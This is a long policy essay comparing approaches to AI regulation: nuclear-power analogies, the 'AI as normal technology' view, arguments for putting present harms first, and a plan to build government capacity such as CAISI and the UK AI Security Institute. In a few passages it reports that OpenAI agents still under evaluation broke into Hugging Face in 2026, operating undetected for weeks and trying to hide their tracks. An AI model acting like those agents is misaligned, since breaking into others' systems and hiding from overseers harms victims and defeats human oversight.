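Nuclear power is perhaps the best example of a technology whose safety rules may have done more harm than good. A company in the United States needs a federal license to build and run a reactor. In 2012, regulators approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, their first approval of new construction since 1978. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate, while utilities kept burning coal. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power causes about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Rules that made each reactor safer may therefore have caused deaths by keeping coal plants running. Similarly, rules that delay AI could lead to the deaths of patients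 who would have benefited from drugs it helped to discover.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to regulation. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, borrowing became more expensive, and utilities were canceling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Regulators also imposed many of the most expensive requirements after that accident, so they were acting on experience. Supporters of early AI rules can argue from this that a frightened public may demand harsher rules after an accident than a legislature would have written beforehand.

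Narayanan and Kapoor think that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with otherwise benign AI. Even that comparison is limited, because a reactor takes years to build, stays in one place and does most of its damage nearby, while a company can copy a model in minutes and run thousands of instances at once. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, discusses a different problem with the weapons comparison. Governments could partly control the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match the most capable systems within months. Advanced chips come closest, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect export controls to do little to keep dangerous capabilities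 from spreading.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, also for the Knight Institute, makes the most developed case against drastic early intervention. They use "normal" to mean that people can remain in control of AI as a tool, and that its effects will depend on human institutions as well as on the technology. Their case doesn't rely on a general distrust of government, or on the view that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

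Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that a forecast of AI progress can easily conflate. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, individuals and firms decide to adopt them, and finally organizations and laws adapt so that the products become useful. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. For example, an AI model might pass a medical exam years before hospitals change their records, staffing and insurance to make use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities improve rapidly. They think recursive self-improvement wouldn't greatly change this timeline, because a better model can't remove obstacles outside the model.

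"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's effects will emerge slowly enough for governments to watch and respond. It also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because its main downsides would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. The paper instead recommends resilience, or improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include paying people to report software flaws, helping hospitals, schools and power grids test their defenses against cyberattacks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA to guard against engineered diseases. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Most of them require public money and planning, so following this advice would still take substantial government work. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal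 scholarship, adds that the argument does not extend to laws about the harms of existing AI.

The argument for waiting is weakest where AI can do damage before organizations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in their essay on government intervention, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. An attacker, they wrote, does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They argued that defenders can usually benefit from the same tools, as happened with earlier software that finds security flaws automatically, but did not expect the transition to be smooth by default. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI may not continue to behave like past technologies.

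### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks materialize when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the break-ins of summer 2026 were still under evaluation. That September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity, because they had not given enough weight to how uneven its abilities are.

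They argue that the incidents support their claim of continuity, because dangerous behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. There is some precedent for learning this way. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, describes the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that infected about a tenth of the internet in 1988. Experts then created a dedicated computer emergency response team. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* even suggests that people should welcome such incidents because they give institutions time to prepare.

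This evidence is biased, because outsiders learn about the agents that fail to hide. Ball, now OpenAI's vice president of strategic futures, was especially troubled that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks", according to Silicon Prairies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves leave open whether the public reaction will change how companies behave.

Their policy advice has moved somewhat toward early action. They want policymakers to clarify that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They also want urgent investment in AI control, which means placing external limits on what a system can do, whatever it tries to do. They still oppose broad restrictions on which models companies may release. The incidents thus weakened their assumption that harm occurs only after deployment, but did much less to weaken their forecast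 of slow economic change.

### The political cost of early warnings

Even people who fear transformative AI have a tactical reason to wait. Leicht (2024) points out in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that a law about future risks burdens companies with reports and new bureaucracy as soon as it takes effect, but does not noticeably improve anyone's life. Its benefits come later, and if it does prevent a disaster, its supporters will struggle to prove that the disaster would have happened without it.

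Early warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. To justify strict rules, advocates have to describe something frightening. They may say it is unlikely, but Leicht thinks politicians remember the scenario and forget the caveats. In his example, warnings about AI-designed pathogens made some decision-makers feel more urgency than the evidence justified, and advocates who had emphasized biological risks lost credibility when studies suggested that the current risks were limited. He also observes that the fight over SB 1047 left an organized opposition that could quickly reassemble against the next bill.

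Leicht thought advocates could wait because more tangible harms would eventually persuade people. He conceded that this argument is weaker if AI's dangers grow in sudden jumps without warning. The break-ins of 2026 partly support him, since they drew more public attention to AI risk than years of hypothetical examples had. But they also restored some credibility to people who had warned early about autonomous hacking, so speaking up before the harm occurs can be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with much of the AI safety community, credit it with keeping up pressure on the companies.

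### Waiting is a choice too

The main objection to waiting is that Collingridge's power problem gets worse in the meantime, so a legislature that does nothing is also making a choice. A reader of Ball's essay argued that by the time lawmakers know which rules are wise, AI may have become too bitter a political issue for them to pass those rules. This is plausible given Ball's own forecast of a populist backlash and a debate less and less connected to reality.

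Opponents of new rules answer that existing law would still cover AI while legislators wait. ICLE points to statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety that apply whatever technology a company uses. Dickinson and Frazier rely mainly on the common law, the principles that judges develop case by case. A company that knowingly keeps publishing a chatbot's false statements about someone can be liable for defamation, even though no human wrote them. If an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask whether its design was defective, its warnings inadequate or its operator careless. Lawsuits also uncover facts about what went wrong, and a judge can adapt "reasonable care" to a new system without a new statute.

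Ball is less confident about relying on liability. In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, he imagines a company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and one of them defames a competitor. The company, the startup that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model might all share the blame, and plaintiffs would have reason to sue whichever had the most money. A single judge could end up setting policy for the entire industry. He notes that American law has usually protected railroad, electricity and internet providers from liability for their customers' misuse. Ball proposes that private bodies certify developers under government oversight, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. OpenAI would benefit from limits on liability, though Ball made this argument in his own newsletter in early 2025.

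Criminal law also has a gap. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and prosecutors might struggle to prove that intent if a company's AI agents broke in without being told to.

Existing law works best when a court can identify the victim, trace the cause and make somebody pay. It fits extreme risks poorly, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power, where private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major accident. In 1957, without waiting for an accident, it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised government money to help compensate victims. Congress also kept the licensing system, since the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking damage it could never pay for.

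## The case for putting present harms first

Both of the previous positions are about harm that has mostly not happened yet. A third group of critics wants lawmakers to start with the harm that AI systems already do. These critics generally favor regulation, often strict regulation, but they don't think that speculation about future systems should set its agenda. They make three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

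- AI is hurting people now, and those people have a stronger claim on a legislature than possible future victims do.
- The evidence on present harms is better, so policies against them are more likely to work.
- Talk of future catastrophe serves the companies that cause the present harms.

The best-known statement of this position is a reply to an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 2,000 people signed its letter. Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute published a reply by its founder Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues (DAIR, 2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading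 prejudice and polluting public information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose synthetic media, document their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and the workers traumatized by filtering AI output.

Others soon made the same argument. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the New York research institute Data & Society, endorsed DAIR's reply and called for laws based on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House had published in 2022.

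### Three documented harms

An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in health care among the existing dangers of AI. Researchers and journalists have quantified all three.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, 17.7 percent were Black. Without the bias, the share would have been 46.5 percent.

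In January 2025, the Washington Post reported that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after facial recognition software misidentified them. The true number is unknown because police seldom disclose that they used the software.

The deepfake figures are much larger. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine users' prompts, so its estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

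### Do present victims have the stronger claim?

The moral argument is clearest in the case of the arrests. A man the police jailed because of a software error has a claim against particular people who wronged him and can compensate him, while nobody has yet wronged the possible victims of a future system. Many of the people DAIR wrote about also have little money or political influence, so they have few other ways to get help if lawmakers neglect them.

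But legislatures try to prevent future harms as well as repair past wrongs. They write building codes to protect tenants who have not moved in yet, and few people would say these codes must wait until the state has compensated everyone hurt in earlier fires.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its contrast with longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is among the most important moral tasks of our time. DAIR calls longtermism a dangerous ideology. Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of security expert Bruce Schneier, warns that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. This is a serious objection to anyone who would weigh trillions of unborn people against people harmed today.

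The objection is weaker against binding rules for frontier models, because the argument for those rules doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. If AI could cause a catastrophe within ten or twenty years, as Bengio and Hinton's group feared, most of the victims would be people alive now, including the gig workers and immigrants whom DAIR wants to protect. Hardly any of the victims would be alive now if the danger is a century away, so the moral disagreement is partly about timing.

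### Does better evidence mean higher priority?

Good evidence makes it easier to find a remedy and check that it works. Nobody can test a rule against loss of control the way researchers tested a fix for the biased algorithm. After Obermeyer and colleagues reported the bias, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed it in data on 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the algorithm to predict health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent on one measure.

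Other present harms are harder to measure. Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, by Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, cites an estimate that a medium-sized data center uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, but adds that the size of the environmental impact is uncertain because the necessary data is not public. The disclosure DAIR demands would help reduce that uncertainty. DAIR's warning that synthetic media endangers public information is partly a forecast, since it concerns how people will react to the media as well as how much of it there is.

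Even where the evidence on a present harm is good, a less certain danger may deserve more attention because it is so much worse. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) used this argument against the *Nature* editorial. His principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. NASA did not follow it in 1986, when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather after engineers had warned that the seals in the booster rockets might fail. All seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

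Price suggests that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which by his rough count has one serious accident per ten million flights. He concludes that people who want to set aside warnings from leading scientists need an extremely strong case, and that *Nature* did not have one.

This is a good argument for investigating the risk, but it does not show that a law would reduce it. Suppose a rule against some present harm would certainly save 100,000 lives, and there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. If a rule for frontier models cost the same and reduced that chance by a tenth, it would save eight million lives on average and would be far better. If it reduced the chance by only a thousandth of its size, it would save 80,000 on average, and the rule against the present harm would be better. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the effect of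 any actual bill. Evidence therefore still matters a great deal in setting priorities, mainly because it shows which policies work.

Price's principle can also be abused, since someone can always demand attention to a less likely danger by describing a bigger catastrophe. He relies on experts to exclude far-fetched dangers. That works better for rocket seals, where the engineers had designed the part that failed, than for superintelligence, which leading researchers disagree about.

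### Do the warnings serve the industry?

*AI's False Gods*, the first chapter of the AI Now Institute's report on the power of technology companies, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), develops this charge at length. The institute argues that the promise of AGI attracts investment and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already affecting their citizens. It adds that this promise makes technologists the main experts in fields they don't know, while nurses have to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed data centers' harm to the climate by saying that people were not organized to solve climate change anyway and AI had a better chance.

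Schmidt was making a promise about AI, but the charge is also meant to cover warnings. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of extinction has much the same effect, because it portrays flawed systems as all-powerful and encourages a race to keep them from China. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, points out that industry leaders who signed a public statement about the risk of extinction had also proposed rules that would "further cement their power".

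Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the charge into steps and find most of them poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were spreading, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. They also note that companies facing regulation usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. They are more cautious about whether attention to future risks takes any away from present harms, and accept that there may be some trade-offs.

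Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. It makes more sense to check the paper's evidence than to judge its claims by who gains from them, which would mean dismissing the paper. The evidence is stronger on who else signs the warnings than on what companies privately hope to gain from them.

The same applies to AI companies. If a company profits from a claim, nobody should accept it on the company's word alone, but the profit does not make it false. Independent evidence can help settle whether the claim is true. Bengio, a university researcher, places catastrophic outcomes on the same spectrum of risks as AI's other harms. On the other side, AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That result counts against the forecasts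 regardless of who benefits from them, although it predates the 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents did real damage without being AGI.

Companies can also benefit from a focus on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of speculative predictions about AI. At the time, Meta let anyone download its most capable models for free, which strict rules about future risks might have restricted. Neither Clegg's motive nor OpenAI's motives are evidence about whether DAIR's position is right.

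President Trump made a related argument when he expressed suspicion of AI leaders who asked for regulation that could bankrupt them. In the posts of September 14, 2026 that WLRN quotes, he questioned the leaders' motives, as AI Now does, but did not say that the warnings made them money. He also reached the opposite policy conclusion from AI Now, which wants much tighter control of these companies. His argument partly undermines itself, because if strict regulation would bankrupt the companies, their leaders were speaking against their own interests, which usually makes people more believable. His suspicion makes more sense if they expected the rules to be weak or to hurt their rivals more.

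The charge is more useful for writing rules than for judging whether the risk is real. A legislature that takes the risk of extinction seriously can still refuse to let the largest developers design the licensing system and ask who couldn't afford a license.

### How present harms could add up

Another version of the position accepts that the long-term future matters and argues that present harms threaten it. If transformative AI arrives, people will need trusted courts, elections and sources of information to decide what to do about it. A government that lets AI weaken these institutions now will be less able to respond.

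Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, set out how this might happen. They borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. War between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that AI already in use could be a risk factor in several ways, none of which requires AGI.

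| What AI affects | How | What it could make more likely or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | arms races, cyberattacks | nuclear war, engineered pandemics, unsafe AGI |
| Relations between states and companies | lobbying, companies that are hard to regulate | poor political decisions about any danger |
| Relations between states and citizens | mass surveillance | a lasting repressive regime |
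| Public information | disinformation, polarization | pandemics, climate change, poor political decisions |

Some of these links have at least partial precedents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, false claims about vaccines spread widely on social media, where algorithms determine what people see. The spread of such claims could make a deadlier disease harder to contain. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted news organizations on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

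Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank relations between states as the most important pathway, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They call the ranking highly uncertain, since they had no estimates of how strong each link is. They also mostly left out ways AI could reduce the same risks, such as by helping to detect cyberattacks.

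In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further and argues that such harms could accumulate and cause an existential catastrophe. Existential risk from AI is usually pictured as decisive, with a superintelligent system suddenly destroying or permanently crippling civilization. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Greenhouse gases work similarly, since each emission is minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

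The argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small failure spreads from one part to others, which amplify it, and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. In it, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, people who no longer trust official information are less likely to cooperate in an emergency.

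The scenario explains how a collapse could happen but gives little reason to expect one. Societies often recover from shocks, and Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate where the threshold lies. The hypothesis also loses much of the original advantage of focusing on present harms. Researchers can measure a biased algorithm's effect on patients fairly well, but the claim that such effects will add up to the end of civilization is at least as speculative as the claim that a superintelligence will escape control.

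This argument would also change which present harms come first. A government worried about accumulation would concentrate on surveillance and disinformation, because these could weaken its ability to respond to other problems. It might do less about employers who use software to underpay workers, although those workers are losing money now. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. People who care about present victims for their own sake therefore have reason to be wary of the argument, even though it makes their cause more attractive to people who worry about extinction.

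For some policies, the order of priorities hardly matters. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same tests can reveal both that a model produces abusive text and that it gives out dangerous information. They add that amending an existing law against present harms to cover a new threat is easier than starting from nothing.

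Other policies help with only one kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that removing biased and toxic material from training data might do nothing about existential risk. A law that let job applicants challenge an algorithm's decision would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, and a shutdown mechanism for frontier models would not help someone the police arrest because of a false facial recognition match.

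## The case for building government capacity now and deciding on rules later

In "Radical Optionality" (April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose leaving most decisions about regulating transformative AI until governments know more. They think detailed rules written today would probably be bad, as people who want to wait argue. But they also agree with supporters of early rules that governments will be too late if they start preparing only once the danger is plain. They therefore want governments to start now to build the means to regulate, including expert staff, sources of information and legal powers that officials can adapt.

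"Optionality" means having good choices available later, and "radical" describes how much governments would commit to preparation. Winter and Bullock would have them put in "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" while placing only negligible burdens on AI companies.

### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock think that anyone who accepts four assumptions should support this strategy:

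1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should respond.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Institutions that can provide the oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

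They leave the defense of the first assumption to the large literature on forecasts. The argument in Bullock's shorter version (2026), for the online publication AI Frontiers, requires only a small chance of transformative AI over the next 15 years or so.

They support the third assumption with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Even someone who thinks regulators ruined nuclear power would not let private individuals buy as many warheads as they liked. The comparison doesn't show that AI will be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but the assumption requires only that governments will end up intervening somehow. Events soon supported it. By July 2026 the Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

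The fourth assumption is truer of some kinds of capacity than others. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the institute was testing unreleased models within a year. A government that pays well and hires freely can apparently learn quickly how to test models. New legal powers and reforms to civil service hiring usually take longer.

### Why not regulate first?

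The strictest version of the precautionary principle would prohibit a technology until its makers proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future, since every important technology carries some risk. They also object that it ignores the harm a prohibition can do. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating.

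An argument for precaution that is harder to answer is that human extinction would be infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI could also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its possible benefits may also be infinite. They add that research would continue in authoritarian countries, so restrictions in democracies might not make the world safer. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks infinite stakes settle the matter, but it doesn't show which outcome is more likely. For that, they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is a poor guide to extinction, because no one would have survived to record a technology that caused it.

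Winter and Bullock reject detailed anticipatory rules because governments have been bad at predicting technology, as with the Audio Home Recording Act, and because rules are hard to change once an industry has adapted to them. They admit that their own plan also depends on predictions, but these are much vaguer. Skilled staff would be useful whether the main danger turned out to be cyberattacks, engineered diseases or something nobody has thought of, while a licensing test has to specify what the regulator is looking for.

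They also make a political argument to people who want stricter rules. In April they saw no realistic chance of an international ban on frontier AI or a halt to data center construction in the near future, whereas California and New York have already passed transparency laws. Someone who wants a ban can therefore support capacity building in the meantime. The argument is reasonable as long as the smaller measures don't give legislators an excuse to stop there.

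### What governments would build

Much of the plan aims to get information to officials, because companies know far more about their models than officials do. Winter and Bullock want companies to report sensitive details, such as the results of internal safety tests, to a government office that can keep them confidential. If officials later need to write a rule, they can base it on what models actually do, and they will already have practice handling trade secrets.

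The United States nearly had such a requirement. Under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly report their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work behind the reports, most of which large developers already do. When the bureau asked for comments, the companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

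The California and New York laws make companies publish their policies for preventing catastrophes, which lets academics and campaigners spot problems that a small agency would miss. The next step would be for independent auditors to check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. If a legislature later wanted to make such plans binding, it would already have people who could check compliance. Audits cost companies more than reports do, but Winter and Bullock still consider the burden fairly small if auditors protect trade secrets.

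Whistleblower protection would help when a company leaves something out of its reports. California's law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect people who report a substantial and specific danger even if no one has broken the law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company that released a similar model to the public without warning would probably not have broken any law.

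Information also has to reach the people who need it. Winter and Bullock want secure channels between agencies and between allied governments, and legal assurance that companies can share safety information without violating antitrust law. Officials could then coordinate an emergency response through channels they already used. Britain and Australia took a step toward this in May 2026, when their AI institutes agreed to share information on frontier models and possibly exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

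Governments would also test models themselves and pay for a wider group of independent testers. Test results give a government evidence that doesn't come from the developer, so the government can restrict one dangerous model without restricting all of them. In the United States, testing models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the center into law and expand its role.

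Security standards would protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Delaying the release of a dangerous model, whether by the company's choice or by government order, doesn't help if another country has already stolen the weights. The standards would be voluntary at first, though the government could require companies that want federal contracts to meet them, as the Pentagon already does with cybersecurity.

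Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure, and they want governments to recruit more talent than their current duties require. Because private employers sometimes pay orders of magnitude more, Winter and Bullock suggest faster hiring, better pay and a reserve corps of outside experts for emergencies. Without such people, an agency could have all the right powers but still not understand the reports it received.

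Winter and Bullock oppose broad preemption of state AI laws before Congress has passed federal rules to replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a ban on state regulation would probably remain in place without any federal rules. They would let states act by default, and preempt particular state laws once a federal standard made them redundant or they proved too burdensome. They also favor definitions that agencies can update and if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met.

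### Is almost any cost justified?

Winter and Bullock claim that the money would be well spent even with a 95 percent chance of wasting it. They write that the stakes are so high that a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

How large does the benefit have to be? If a measure has a 5 percent chance of working, the benefit must be 20 times the cost just to break even. To repay the cost a thousand times over on average, it must be 20,000 times the cost. Take a budget of $84 million a year, which is what IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI would need to carry out everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it:

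| Benefit if the measure works | Average benefit at a 5 percent chance | Compared with the $84 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | a loss |
| $1.68 billion | $84 million | breaks even |
| $1.68 trillion | $84 billion | a thousand times the cost |

"Some" benefit is therefore not enough. If the center only helped a few agencies buy better software, most of the money would be wasted. But a measure that prevents a disaster could plausibly be worth $1.68 trillion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly ten times as much. The 5 percent is harder to justify, because it has to be the chance that a year of this spending makes the difference between disaster and safety, which is much lower than the chance that the center does good work. If transformative AI has a 20 percent chance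 of arriving in time, and the measure has a 5 percent chance of helping when it does, the overall chance is only 1 percent.

The argument also gets weaker as budgets grow. A $100 billion measure with a 5 percent chance of working breaks even only if success would bring $2 trillion in benefits. Similar reasoning could justify nearly unlimited spending on pandemics or nuclear war, and no government can fund all three without limit.

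More seriously, the example leaves out measures that backfire. The program has a 5 percent chance of benefit, a 95 percent chance of waste, and no chance of harm. If the $84 million had a 5 percent chance of doing $1.68 trillion of good and a 2 percent chance of doing equally large harm, it would still gain about $50 billion on average. If the chance of harm rose to 6 percent, it would lose about $17 billion, and making the program cheaper would hardly help. The program could do harm if, for example, hackers stole an agency's confidential files on models' weaknesses, or officials relaxed because a model passed a test that missed its most dangerous ability.

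Winter and Bullock limit the argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. With that limit, it shows that governments should worry much less about the price of a measure than about whether it works, but it doesn't show that any particular measure works. The sums under discussion are small enough that the radical version of the argument is hardly necessary. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter jet.

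### The American, British and European bodies

The United States spends little on CAISI, the office meant to understand frontier AI. Congress gave the center $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and IFP also counts $5 million from a loan spread over two years. For 2027, the administration asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory funding overall, according to *NIST Budget Update*, an official presentation (Gates and Szakal 2026). The request would pay for little more than a "limited" center with basic tests and standards, which IFP calculates would need $26 million.

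Congress has considered giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) more money. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount but withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

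The center has had trouble with leadership as well as money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). The administration has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, the Associated Press (2026) found in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its AI safety research. It does still produce some guidance, and NIST lists a new document from it on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

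Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*. That budget is around eight times CAISI's annual appropriation, and Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times the staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. The institute cannot order companies to do anything, but its findings reach other parts of government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models, and credited CAISI with none.

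The European AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, and many of them are lawyers, policy specialists and administrators. Winter and Bullock report that the EU is struggling to fill technical posts, partly because of slow hiring and political pressure to hire from every member state. In an interview with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, they warned that the EU risks having rules that it lacks the expertise to enforce (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*).

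### Does the plan suit the industry?

A strategy that is funded by taxpayers and requires only an occasional email from companies will naturally appeal to those companies. This concern came up when Bullock appeared on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. In Britain, the technology trade body techUK had also asked for more money for the AI Security Institute, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomes the extra £120 million as a "win".

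Bullock is open about this and expects companies to benefit. If the public suddenly demanded regulation, a company would rather face a regulator that understood the technology than one that panicked. That is a sensible reason to support the plan, and it doesn't make the plan bad for everyone else. But companies would also have reason to support it if they expected the expensive rules never to come. Their support for better-funded testing in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a regulator used the results to stop a release.

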